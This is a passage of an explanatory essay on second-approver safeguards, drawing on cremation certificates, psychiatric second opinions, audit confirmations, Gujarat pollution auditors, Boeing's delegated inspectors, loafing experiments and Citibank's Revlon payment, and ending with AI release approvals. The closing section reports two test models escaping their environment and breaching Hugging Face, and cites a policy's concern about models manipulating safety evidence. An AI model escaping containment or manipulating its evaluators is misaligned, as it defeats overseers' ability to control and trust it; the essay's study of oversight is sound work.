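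None of these figures can show whether the system would stop another Shipman, because doctors who murder their patients are so rare that many years without a case would prove very little. The same was true of Form C before 1998.

### Two other people on the ward

Section 58 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* goes further than Form C did by specifying whom the second approver must consult. It applies when a hospital wants to continue a detained patient's psychiatric medication more than three months after it began, and the patient refuses or cannot consent. Except in an emergency, the hospital needs a certificate from a second-opinion appointed doctor, a psychiatrist appointed in England by the Care Quality Commission, the health regulator.

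Before certifying that the treatment is appropriate, this doctor must consult two people who have been professionally involved in the patient's treatment, neither of whom may be the clinician in charge. One must be a nurse. The other must not be a nurse or a doctor, and might be a psychologist, pharmacist or occupational therapist.

Requiring two professions makes sense for the same reason that combining methods with different weaknesses helps. A night nurse may know that the patient can hardly stay awake, while an occupational therapist may have seen that his hands shake too much to hold a cup. But both normally belong to the team whose leader proposed the treatment, and they will keep working with that leader after the visiting psychiatrist leaves. They can supply facts the leader left out, but they may hesitate to contradict the leader openly.

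The question the second doctor asks also matters. Many Form C doctors thought their job was to decide whether a colleague's conclusion was reasonable, and second-opinion psychiatrists used to take a similar approach. In 2001 the Court of Appeal held in *Wilkinson*, a case about a patient at Broadmoor high-security hospital, that second-opinion psychiatrists must form their own view of whether the treatment should go ahead. In 2002 it held in *Wooder* that they must also give written reasons, which the patient should normally be able to see.

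In past years the Care Quality Commission has reported that roughly a quarter of second opinions changed the treatment plan. This suggests that the psychiatrists did more than endorse what they were told, although a change can be as small as a lower maximum dose. The figure is only indirect evidence that consulting the two consultees works, because the changes may have come from what the psychiatrists learned from the patient or the notes.

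The *Mental Health Act 2025* will bring the check forward from three months to two. Except in urgent cases, it will also require a second opinion before a hospital overrides a refusal by a patient with the capacity to decide, or a valid refusal made in advance. These changes are among the reforms the government is introducing in stages.

### Asking the bank

Auditors find out how much money a company has by asking its bank, a form of independent questioning that needs no tact. This procedure is called external confirmation. The international standard, *ISA 505*, requires the auditor to control the exchange by deciding what to ask and whom, checking the address, sending the request without going through the client, and having the bank reply directly to the auditor.

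These details matter. Russell Wasendorf, who founded the American futures broker Peregrine Financial Group, got round the procedure by giving a post office box as his bank's address. When a request to confirm the balance arrived there, he filled in a false figure and sent the form back. He deceived auditors and regulators in this and other ways for nearly 20 years. The fraud collapsed in 2012, when the broker's regulator began getting confirmations from banks electronically. More than $200 million of customers' money was missing.

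Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large sums that a trustee supposedly held for it in a Singapore bank. According to press reports in 2020, its auditor, EY, did not get confirmation from the bank in its audits for 2016 to 2018, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. EY therefore had evidence from outside the company, but it came from Wirecard's own trustee, who supposedly held the money in doubt.

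Wirecard later said the money had moved to two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said Wirecard was not a client and the documents showing its accounts were forgeries. EY refused to approve the 2019 accounts, which were supposed to include €1.9 billion of this cash, about a quarter of the balance sheet. Wirecard admitted the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days. EY said it was the victim of a sophisticated international fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

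The forgeries were presumably good, but forging a document is much easier than controlling how a real bank replies to an auditor who found its address independently. American rules now put more weight on evidence from the bank itself. For audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025, the PCAOB's *AS 2310* requires auditors to confirm cash with the bank or get the information by directly accessing the bank's records. A bank employee who is in on the fraud can still defeat either method, but the client then has to corrupt someone at an institution that the auditor can check is real, whereas Shipman only had to name a witness whom nobody would call.

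## Who chooses the second approver and what a refusal does

A second sign-off protects nobody if the first signer can pick an approver who doesn't ask careful questions. Shipman chose who countersigned his cremation forms, and the FBI's fingerprint examiners could choose their own verifiers. Even when someone else chooses the approver, that person may hesitate to refuse if a refusal changes nothing or puts their job at risk.

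### Shopping for an approval

A first signer who knows the approvers can start with a lenient one. Suppose three approvers wrongly pass 2%, 8% and 20% of bad cases. A bad case assigned to one of them at random has a 10% chance of getting through. Sending it to the most lenient one doubles that chance to 20%, and if that approver passes it, there is no refusal on file to make an inspector suspicious.

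Someone who doesn't know which approvers are lenient can keep asking. If each approver wrongly passes 10% of bad cases and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n approvers passes a bad case is

$$1-(1-0.1)^n,$$

which is 10% for one approver, 19% for two and 27.1% for three. A shopper gains less if the approvers all miss the same cases. If each misses 91% of a hard tenth of bad cases and 1% of the rest, trying three approvers raises the chance only from 10% to 12.7%, because a case that can fool anybody has usually fooled the first person asked.

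Shopping for an approver doesn't require bad intent. A signer might use two approvers, one who refuses one case in five and another who refuses one in twenty. If he thinks each refusal is unfair and switches to the other approver, the lenient one will get 80% of his cases in the long run. If approvers earn a fee per case, the strict one loses income by refusing more often and has a reason to become more lenient.

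A flat ban on asking again would be harsh, since approvers also refuse good cases. If each wrongly refuses 5% of them, allowing another attempt cuts the share of good cases refused to 0.25%. A better rule is to make the signer disclose earlier refusals in the file, because otherwise an approval that followed refusals looks the same as one given at the first attempt. Suppose one in 100 of the cases that reach these approvers is bad. A case that passes at the first attempt is then bad about one time in 940, and one that passes after two refusals about one time in four.

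### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on taking the choice of examiner away from the party being examined comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the environmental regulator and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. The auditors had no veto, but a reported reading within the legal limit was much like an approval because it gave the regulator no reason to act.

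Factories could still shop for an auditor, even though auditors had to requalify every two years, could lose their certification for false reports, and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. An auditor who lost one client to the three-year limit could use a reputation for leniency to win another. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800), but factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and auditors and factories both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

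The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. For a randomly chosen half of them, the researchers changed several things at once:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor. These colleges never audited such factories themselves, so they were not competing for the same clients.
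- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also re-checked a sample of factories still under the old system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. The re-checks found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported nearly 85%. The auditors also tended to place readings just under the limit. For soot and dust from boilers, 73% of their readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-checks. (An auditor who invents a number has good reason to pick an unremarkable one.)

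Under the new system, the gap between the compliance rates reported by auditors and re-checkers shrank from 29 percentage points to about 5. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the reform changed how the same firms behaved rather than just attracting more honest ones.

The factories in the reformed group responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research network to which the experimenters belong, reports a 28% fall. The drop came mainly from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison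 group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had evidence that those readings were genuine.

Nearly all the improvement was at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose, probably because more honest reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against factories at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against factories less than 50% over it.

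#### Which parts of the reform worked

The experiment shows that the package worked, but not how much random assignment contributed, because every factory in the reformed group also had the central fee and the re-checks. There were too few factories to test each part separately.

Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, after falling through the previous year. This is only suggestive, because the bonus started for the whole group at once and something else that changed that season could be responsible. The evidence for re-checks is weaker still. Under the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a surprise re-check.

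Higher fees alone probably would not have helped, because an auditor whom nobody checks can keep the extra money, or hand some of it back to the client, and go on inventing numbers. Re-checks alone would leave the client free to hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment alone would leave an underpaid auditor with little reason to visit the factory. Copying only the random draw, the cheapest part of the package, therefore seems unwise.

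Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015, using software to assign auditors so that neither they nor the regulator can influence the match. According to 3ie, the non-profit that funded the evaluation, auditors under this scheme receive a set fee and academic auditors re-check their work. 3ie does not mention a bonus for accuracy, the component with the best evidence of its own.

Other fields can't copy all of this. Re-checking a psychiatrist's opinion costs more than re-measuring a factory's waste water, which a college can do ten days later. No one can pay a bonus for accuracy when the right answer is unknown. An outsider may also need months to understand a complicated client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year.

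### The Dutch network of euthanasia consultants

Dutch law requires a doctor to consult an independent physician before performing euthanasia, and the doctor can choose any physician who is independent. Most use SCEN (Support and Consultation on Euthanasia in the Netherlands), a network of trained doctors that the Royal Dutch Medical Association set up in 1997. *Complexities in consultations in case of euthanasia or physician-assisted suicide*, a survey of SCEN doctors, reports that they carry out 78% of these consultations.

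The doctor contacts the network, which generally supplies a member who is on call in the region, so the doctor doesn't choose a particular person. *Independent assessment*, guidance from the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees, which review each case afterwards, calls this route "customary and advisable". The guidance rules out consultants with family or business ties to the doctor and, in principle, anyone with a broader working relationship.

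Doctors can also ask a member for informal advice early on, but that member may not then carry out the formal consultation, according to *Euthanasia in Dementia*, a review of Dutch and Belgian practice. This is sensible because someone who helped shape a decision will find it harder to reject. Members must perform at least 20 consultations every five years to stay certified, according to the same review. If doctors picked their own consultants, a strict one might struggle to reach 20, but an on-call rota avoids this problem.

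Trained consultants have found the legal criteria met in about 91% of consultations. After an unfavourable opinion, the doctor can drop the request, ask for another consultation if the patient's condition changes, or go ahead anyway. About 80% of consultations end in an assisted death. Many patients with a favourable opinion therefore never have one, presumably because they die first or change their minds.

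The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees rarely find fault. In 2023 they received 9,068 reports and found that doctors had failed to meet the criteria in five. Doctors may usually heed an unfavourable opinion, or the committees may be reluctant to condemn a doctor over something nobody can undo. The committees also see only the cases that doctors report.

Doctors may gain little by shopping for a particular kind of consultant. *Obligatory consultation of an independent physician on euthanasia requests in the Netherlands* (Brinkman-Stoppelenburg, Vergouwe and colleagues, 2014) found no clear link between a consultant's judgement and their sex, professional background, experience or training, though consultants were more likely to judge the criteria unmet when the suffering was psychological. This is only partly reassuring, because two consultants of the same age and training can differ a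 lot, and local doctors may know which of them says yes more often.

The network can look for such differences itself. Slides by Onwuteaka and Pasman (2022) for its annual congress describe feedback to members that includes how often they found the criteria met. A consultant who almost never objects may be lenient or may have received mostly straightforward cases. The second explanation is less plausible with a rota, because nobody chooses which cases the consultant gets.

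### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Aircraft certification is the engineering practice most like approving the release of an AI model, because the manufacturer understands the product better than any outsider but cannot deliver it without approval. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an airliner's design with a type certificate. Each finished aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate.

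The FAA delegates much of this work to the manufacturers. Boeing employs and pays a unit of engineers and inspectors who legally represent the FAA when they approve something. The aviation blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (View from the Wing, 2026) defends the arrangement on the ground that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has at least 40,000. An agency that did everything itself would need a far larger staff, or would approve work it had barely examined.

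Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and raised doubts about whether Boeing's delegated engineers could say no. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities reported signs of undue pressure on them. The next year, a congressional investigation published the results of an internal Boeing survey from 2016, during the aircraft's certification. Among the delegated staff who responded, 39% had perceived potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey does not show that pressure caused any particular approval, but a check is less reliable when many of the people responsible for it are afraid to report interference.

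The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates from Boeing for the 737 MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of production defects. Officials tried to return the job to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing reports that the transport department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind that attempt. Problems found in 737 inspections had been increasing, and the case for the 787 rested on three inspections. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, which halted the plan.

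On 26 September 2025, the FAA (2025) announced that it and Boeing would issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks, starting on 29 September. This gave the FAA two sets of results from the same factories to compare. If Boeing's staff had been more lenient, inspectors should have found more defects in the aircraft Boeing passed. In July 2026, the FAA (2026) said production quality findings had been "comparable" over eight months, and Boeing has issued all the certificates for both models since 20 July. The FAA still inspects and audits production, and says this lets its inspectors look for problems earlier in the process.

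Alternating weeks is a clever way to test a delegated approver, and other regulators could copy it. But the FAA's announcement includes no figures. Boeing also knew throughout that its authority depended on the result, so its staff may be less careful now that the comparison has ended. The trial concerned only whether each aircraft matched an approved design. The MAX crashes involved a faulty design, in which flight-control software could push the nose down because of one bad sensor. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether a Boeing engineer would reject a design that his managers wanted to sell.

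The FAA now keeps more of the design review work. It approved the 737 MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026 after almost a decade of review. The FAA says it performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, crew alerts and other novel or safety-critical areas. Delegating routine checks while keeping the unusual ones seems right, provided the regulator decides which checks are routine.

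### What a refusal can do

A refusal by the second approver can block the decision, as in a two-key sign-off. It can also send the case to a third person, as in English breast screening, or only advise the first signer, as in Dutch euthanasia cases. If the rules don't cover earlier refusals, the first signer may simply go to another approver. The table compares these arrangements. It assumes that each honest person wrongly passes 10% of bad cases and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, and that errors are independent. It also assumes that a dishonest first signer passes every bad case and ignores all advice.

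| Effect of the second approver's refusal | Bad cases approved, honest first signer | Good cases refused, honest first signer | Bad cases approved, dishonest first signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the decision | 1% | 9.75% | 10% |
| Sends the case to a third person, who decides | 1.9% | 5.2% | 19% |
| Lets the first signer try up to two more approvers | 2.7% | 5.0% | 27% |
| Advises; an honest first signer heeds half of refusals | 5.5% | 7.4% | 100% |

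Letting a refusal block the decision gives the best protection against deceit but also stops the most good cases. Sending refusals to a third person nearly halves the number of good cases refused, but nearly doubles the number of bad ones approved. In this calculation, the third person is just one more chance to get approval. In practice, they should do better than that if someone other than the first signer chooses them and they read the reasons for the refusal, because they then know what to look for.

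The second approver also needs less courage to refer a case for another opinion than to block it. A person whose refusal will cancel a product launch may decide that a fault isn't so serious. Suppose approvers report every fault they notice if a refusal only refers the case, but keep quiet about some if it blocks the decision. If the first signer is dishonest, referral then works better than blocking if approvers would otherwise keep quiet about more than a tenth of the faults they notice.

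An advisory refusal is useless against a dishonest signer unless someone reviews the case afterwards. The Dutch system therefore depends on the review committee and on doctors reporting what they did. But an advisory refusal has the merit of keeping responsibility with the doctor who acts instead of splitting it between two signers.

Any of these arrangements should probably also keep a record of each case. The record needs to start when the first signer sends the case out. If it starts only when the approver decides, a signer who senses trouble can withdraw the case before it is formally refused and try someone else. The next approver should see the record before signing, and an inspector should be able to see which first signers are often refused and which approvers never refuse.

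### Protecting the person who refuses

An approver can feel pressure without an explicit threat. If she thinks that each refusal carries a 2% chance of losing a job worth five years' pay to her, refusing costs her more than a month's pay on average. Approving a bad case may cost her nothing for years, and nothing at all if nobody finds out.

Congress tried to reduce this pressure at Boeing with a 2020 law that made it illegal for supervisors at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with employees who act for the FAA. Boeing also reorganised how it managed those employees. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the law reported that the reorganisation left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that retaliation could still happen through salaries and layoff rankings. The FAA says its inspectors now also watch whether Boeing employees can report safety problems "without fear of retribution".

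Bans on retaliation are worth having, but they are hard to enforce. A manager can nearly always find another reason for a small pay rise, and the employee has to prove the real one. It is safer to take decisions about the approver's pay, promotion and dismissal away from anyone who wants the approval. The central pool in Gujarat did this for fees. (Who pays is also an issue for organisations that evaluate AI models, which a later section covers.)

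Security of tenure goes further by letting an approver serve a fixed term unless someone shows that the approver is incompetent or has committed serious misconduct. An approver with a renewable term may become more lenient as it runs out, so a single long term is better, although it means losing experienced people. Tenure also protects bad approvers, including those who sign everything and those who refuse out of habit, so there has to be some way to remove them. Complaints about approvers will often come from first signers.

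The Dutch medical association (KNMG) reasonably restricts its procedure for questions about a consultant's performance. *Procedure in geval van vragen rond functioneren SCEN-arts* (2021) lets both the doctor who requested a consultation and the consultant's own SCEN group raise concerns, but only when the consultant has repeatedly departed from professional standards or working agreements in a way that causes or could cause problems for patients, relatives or the doctors who consult them. Single complaints go through a separate procedure, so a doctor who is angry about one unfavourable opinion cannot use the performance procedure to remove the consultant who gave it.

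## How a second signature changes the effort of both signers

Even an approver who can't be punished for refusing must examine the case closely enough to find a reason to refuse. When two people are responsible for a decision, each may examine it less closely because the other shares the responsibility, an effect psychologists call social loafing. But the first signer may take more care with a case because a colleague will read it.

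Which effect wins depends on what the first signer stands to lose. Suppose an error that takes effect costs the first signer L on average, allowing for the chance that nobody ever notices it. An error that the second approver catches costs E, in embarrassment or lost standing. If the approver catches a fraction q of errors, each error costs the first signer on average

$$(1-q)L + qE.$$

A second signature gives the first signer more reason to be careful if having a mistake caught by the approver is worse for them than what they would expect to face without an approver, and less reason if it is milder. A payments clerk whose mistakes always surface the next day has a strong reason to be careful, and may relax if a colleague quietly corrects most of them first. A doctor filling in a cremation form has little to fear without a second signer, because cremation will destroy the evidence, so a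 colleague's awkward question may be the only consequence the doctor ever faces.

Sharing the blame gives both signers less reason to be careful, because each then loses less than L if they both miss an error. The second approver also has less reason to fear embarrassment, since usually nobody checks the case afterwards.

### Two people watching one machine

Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant. Participants had to order chemicals, change the coolant and monitor an automated system that diagnosed problems in the reaction chambers. To check a diagnosis fully, they had to open two readings and compare them with it. The researchers told some participants that they alone were responsible for monitoring, and told the others that a partner at the next desk was monitoring the same system and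 that only the team's result would count. A partition separated the partners, who could not talk to each other.

On average, people working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, people with a partner checked 85, and at least one member of each pair checked 125. The difference between 125 and 112 was not statistically significant, and Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can cancel the whole benefit of a second person. Their data don't support a conclusion that strong, because an experiment this small could easily miss a real gain of 13 checks. If both partners had worked independently and as hard as people working alone, they would have covered about 137. The pairs therefore got roughly half the possible gain, about the same as the nurses who checked drugs separately in the 2026 trial.

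Over the 48-minute session, people working alone gradually checked slightly more, and people with partners slightly less. The pairs' advantage was clear in the first eight minutes and mostly disappeared after that.

The automation in that experiment never failed, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many faults they missed. In two earlier experiments with similar tasks (Domeinski, Manzey and colleagues, 2007; Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), people with a partner also checked less and were more likely to overlook a failure. But people working alone checked nearly everything, so pairs had almost no room to do better.

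In two more experiments, Cymek (2018, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*) found that people with a partner noticed 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even together, the partners did no better than one person. If lone workers find 90% of failures, a loss of this size cancels the benefit of adding a partner, because each partner then misses 32.5%, just over the 32% break-even point calculated earlier.

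Some of Cymek's pairs expected individual feedback on their performance afterwards. Each member of these pairs checked about as much as someone working alone and found about as many failures, so the pair together did better than one person. This is encouraging because individual feedback is easy to give.

In a sign-off, one person usually signs after the other. Cymek and Manzey tested this arrangement in 2022, with two people checking the quality of chemical products in turn. When the second person saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less and less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone did.

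People also missed more defects when a robot had checked first. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students searched images of circuit boards for defects. One group worked alone, and the other received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot marked every defect on the first 240 images and missed five on the last 80. Students working with the robot found 3.3 of these five on average, compared with 4.2 for students working alone.

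The students working alone and the robot's partners both searched almost the whole of each board and took their time, so the robot's partners seem to have looked without paying as much attention. Loafing may not be the only reason, because the students working alone had 24 defects to find in every 80 images, while the robot's partners encountered no unmarked defects until the final stage. Second approvers are in a similar position, because a good first signer leaves them very few bad cases to find.

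### Advisers who knew about a second opinion

Sah and Loewenstein (2015), in *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, studied how a second opinion affects the first adviser's honesty. A client had to guess how many of 900 dots on a grid were filled in, but could see only nine of them. An adviser knew the answer was 301. The client earned $5 for a guess within 10 of the truth, while the adviser earned $5 if the guess was too high and $10 if it was at least 100 too high. Some clients also heard from a second adviser, who could study the whole grid but did not know the exact answer, and who was paid for the client's accuracy.

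Among first advisers who knew about the second, 78.7% overstated the number by at least 10, compared with 50.5% of those who did not know. Those who knew were also more willing to admit that they had put their own earnings first. In another experiment, advisers overstated the number by an average of 173 when the client might buy a second opinion for $2, and by 112 when there was no second adviser.

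When clients could pay 50 cents to consult a second adviser who knew the answer, 44.6% of first advisers gave biased advice, compared with 67.3% when the second adviser was expensive or had seen the grid for only ten seconds. A first signer whose approver has ten minutes and half the file has little more reason to worry about the second opinion than the advisers in the second group did.

The prospect of repeat business also reduced overstatement. In a final experiment, where no adviser knew the exact number, first advisers who expected a second opinion overstated by an average of 70 when there was only one round, and by 31 when the client might return for more rounds or go elsewhere.

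These results broadly fit the formula, since advisers have more to lose from dishonesty when they face an expert rival or a client who can leave. But the formula does not explain why a weak rival made advisers more dishonest than having no rival. Sah and Loewenstein think the second opinion gave advisers an excuse, since they rated exaggeration as less unethical when the second opinion was free and certain.

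Clients were still mostly better off with two advisers. In the first experiment, 48% of clients with two advisers guessed correctly, compared with 29% of those with one. A second approver can therefore improve a decision even while making the first signer's work worse. An approver who can veto the decision may protect people better than a second adviser does.

### Sagan's argument about guards

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that adding guards at American nuclear plants, as many experts wanted after the attacks of September 2001, could make the plants less secure. He set out three ways an extra safeguard can backfire.

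Sagan raises three concerns about adding guards. The first is common-cause failure. New guards may share the weaknesses of the existing ones, and each new guard might be the insider who lets the attackers in. The second is shirking, where everyone relies on everyone else. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take bigger risks. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, for example, the booster's manufacturer assured NASA that if the main rubber seal in a joint failed to seat, a second seal would. The cold had stiffened both, and seven astronauts died. The equivalent in a sign-off is a first signer who submits a doubtful case to see what the reviewer thinks.

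Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Sagan in which each additional person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three are then more reliable than one person, but adding more people lowers the crew's reliability, eventually below that of one person. The table shows how this can happen if one guard alone would spot 90% of intruders, each extra guard lowers everyone's rate by 13.5 percentage points (15% of 90%), and the guards' errors are independent.

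| Guards | Each guard spots | At least one guard spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 76.5% | 94.5% |
| 3 | 63% | 94.9% |
| 4 | 49.5% | 93.5% |
| 5 | 36% | 89.3% |

On these numbers, the second guard is well worth having, the third adds almost nothing, and the fifth does harm. The shirking argument is therefore a stronger objection to long chains of approval than to requiring two signatures.

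Two replies appeared the same year. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added some possible harms, such as damage to the guards' sense of belonging to a team, and cited interviews suggesting that these harms were already happening at some plants. But he pointed out, as Sagan had acknowledged, that such arguments show only that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, thought that redundancy as Sagan discussed it had little relevance to nuclear security, and preferred to start from an analysis of the risks. His objection has some force for guards, who can fight side by side and do not merely duplicate each other, but less for signers, because a second approver is there to repeat a judgement that somebody has already made.

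Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Common causes could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking wasted effort and made the common causes worse. Overcompensation did not make the system backfire. A simulation only shows what follows from its assumptions, so this is better evidence that the argument is coherent than that real guards behave this way.

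### Forms signed before the patient arrived

In 2012, the Care Quality Commission made unannounced visits to 249 abortion providers in England, after finding signed blank certificates at one clinic. At 14 sites, all run by the NHS, it found clear evidence that doctors had signed certificates in advance. A colleague could fill in a woman's details later, and the certificate would appear to show that two doctors had considered her case.

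Signing before a woman has been referred is an extreme form of social loafing. A doctor who does this cannot catch any error in her case, so the decision rests entirely on the other doctor. The early signer also cannot have formed an opinion about her in good faith, as the Abortion Act requires.

The Commission found no evidence that women at these sites had received poor care. The doctors may have seen the second signature as an obstacle for patients rather than a safeguard. A parliamentary committee had given that view some support in 2007, when it reported seeing no good evidence that the requirement protected anyone in early pregnancy. If that view is right, Parliament should drop the second signature. Keeping it while doctors sign stacks of blank forms gives the public false assurance and teaches doctors that a legal declaration need not be true.

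### Three approvers at Citibank

On 11 August 2020, Citibank meant to send about $7.8 million in interest to the lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon. It also accidentally sent them nearly $894 million of its own money, which repaid the principal of a loan not due for another three years.

The federal court found in *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021) that Citibank's software, Flexcube, could handle the transaction on Revlon's loan only as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Staff therefore had to divert the principal to an internal "wash account". Otherwise, as Cadwalader's *When Six Eyes Just Aren't Enough* explains, Flexcube would send it to outsiders as an ordinary payment. Under the bank's instructions, staff were to set three fields and enter the wash account's number in each.

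The bank had a "six-eye" procedure for such payments. One employee entered the details, another checked them and a senior manager gave final approval. According to the findings quoted in JD Supra's *Too Complex to Succeed*, all three wrongly believed that setting the "PRINCIPAL" field alone was enough. The manager replied to the request for approval: "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash." Flexcube then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but it did not give the amount, and the staff expected some money to leave because they were paying interest.

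All three may have checked conscientiously that the PRINCIPAL field was set, just as the programmers who forgot about 180 degrees may have tested their work with care, so loafing is not the obvious explanation. More effort of the same kind would not have caught the mistake. An approver could have found it by opening the instructions or, even without knowing anything about Flexcube, by comparing the total leaving the bank with $7.8 million.

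Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for the money back. Some lenders refused, and the district court let them keep about $500 million. An appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022, as Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) notes.

### Telling a working check from a formality

The refusal rate alone does not show whether a check works, though organisations often judge checks by it. Suppose an approver refuses one case in 1,000. Perhaps only one case in 1,000 is bad and the approver catches it every time, or perhaps the approver reads nothing and sends back the occasional form with a missing date. It may also be that first signers used to submit 20 bad cases in every 1,000 and stopped once they knew that someone would find them, so the refusal rate fell because the check worked. The crematoria and the British Medical Association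 had this same disagreement about Form C, and the refusal rate could not settle it.

A refusal rate alone, high or low, doesn't prove that an approver is useful, since someone could refuse one case in ten at random. Comparisons between approvers are more informative if they receive similar cases by rota. If most refuse about 5% and one has refused none of the last 400, chance is not a plausible explanation, and somebody should review that approver's files. Counting the questions an approver asks and the corrections that follow also helps, because a good approver may resolve most doubts without refusing.

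Time records can show that a check did not happen, such as when an approver signs a 40-page file 20 seconds after opening it or signs before the patient was referred. But a long review time doesn't show that the approver was paying attention, as the students who followed the robot demonstrated. People who know they are being timed can also leave the file open without reading it.

Planted test cases measure how often the second signer catches a bad case, which is what matters most. Airport X-ray systems do this by adding an image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, then showing the screener whether they spotted it. For a sign-off, someone other than the two signers has to insert a fault after the first signer has approved the case, and make sure the case never takes effect. Inventing a file is safer than altering a real one, especially in medicine.

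An approver who catches all of 20 planted faults could still have a true miss rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. Catching all of about 60 would lower that limit to 5%. The result also applies only to the kinds of fault the tester thought of. A tester at Citibank who shared the misunderstanding about the three fields would not have planted a case to test it.

Planted cases can improve a check as well as measure it. They give each approver individual feedback, which restored the benefit of a second person in Cymek's experiment. They also give approvers more to find. A doctor who might otherwise come across one murder in 42 years of signing forms could come across two planted contradictions a year.

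Requiring written reasons takes less work, but it helps only if the reasons are specific. An approver can write "I am satisfied that the criteria are met" without opening the file, because it fits every case. A useful reason includes a fact, where the approver found it and why it supports the decision, so an inspector can check a sample. The Citibank manager gave a written reason, but it only restated the belief he shared with his two colleagues. If the form had included a required field for the total leaving the bank, he would have had to find the figure.

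## How AI developers approve releases

Developers of advanced AI usually explain their approvals at far greater length than the Citibank manager did. Before a major release, staff test what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and how easily users can bypass its safeguards. Developers often publish the results in a "system card", a long report on one model. The person who then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable nearly always works for the developer and follows rules the developer wrote.

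A release decision can come at any of four stages:

- Internal use: the developer's own staff use the model for serious work, such as writing code for the next model.
- Limited access: selected customers or testers can use it.
- General access: anyone can use it through an app or connect their own software to it, but the model stays on computers the developer controls.
- Published weights: anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and then run or alter it.

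Publishing a model's weights is the only completely irreversible step. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, though it can't undo what people have already done with the model. Internal use carries risk too, even though it looks like the safest stage, because a model that helps build and test its successor could interfere with that work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists such interference among the dangers it covers, including a model manipulating the evidence people use to judge its safety.

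AI models can also cause harm during testing, too early for a sign-off before public launch to prevent it. In the summer of 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing broke out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Two officers at Anthropic

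Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a policy that took effect on 8 July 2026. Under it, staff specialists write a Risk Report covering all the company's public models and the riskiest of its internal ones. Colleagues criticise the draft, and then the report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any model development or deployment plans that depend on it.

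The policy appears to require sign-off from both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no rule for what happens if they disagree. The most natural reading is that the report needs both approvals, so either officer can stop it. A separate clause supports this reading by making the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions. But a chief executive could also read a joint determination as a decision the two reach by discussion, with the more senior person making the final decision. A sentence stating that nothing goes ahead without both approvals would remove the ambiguity.

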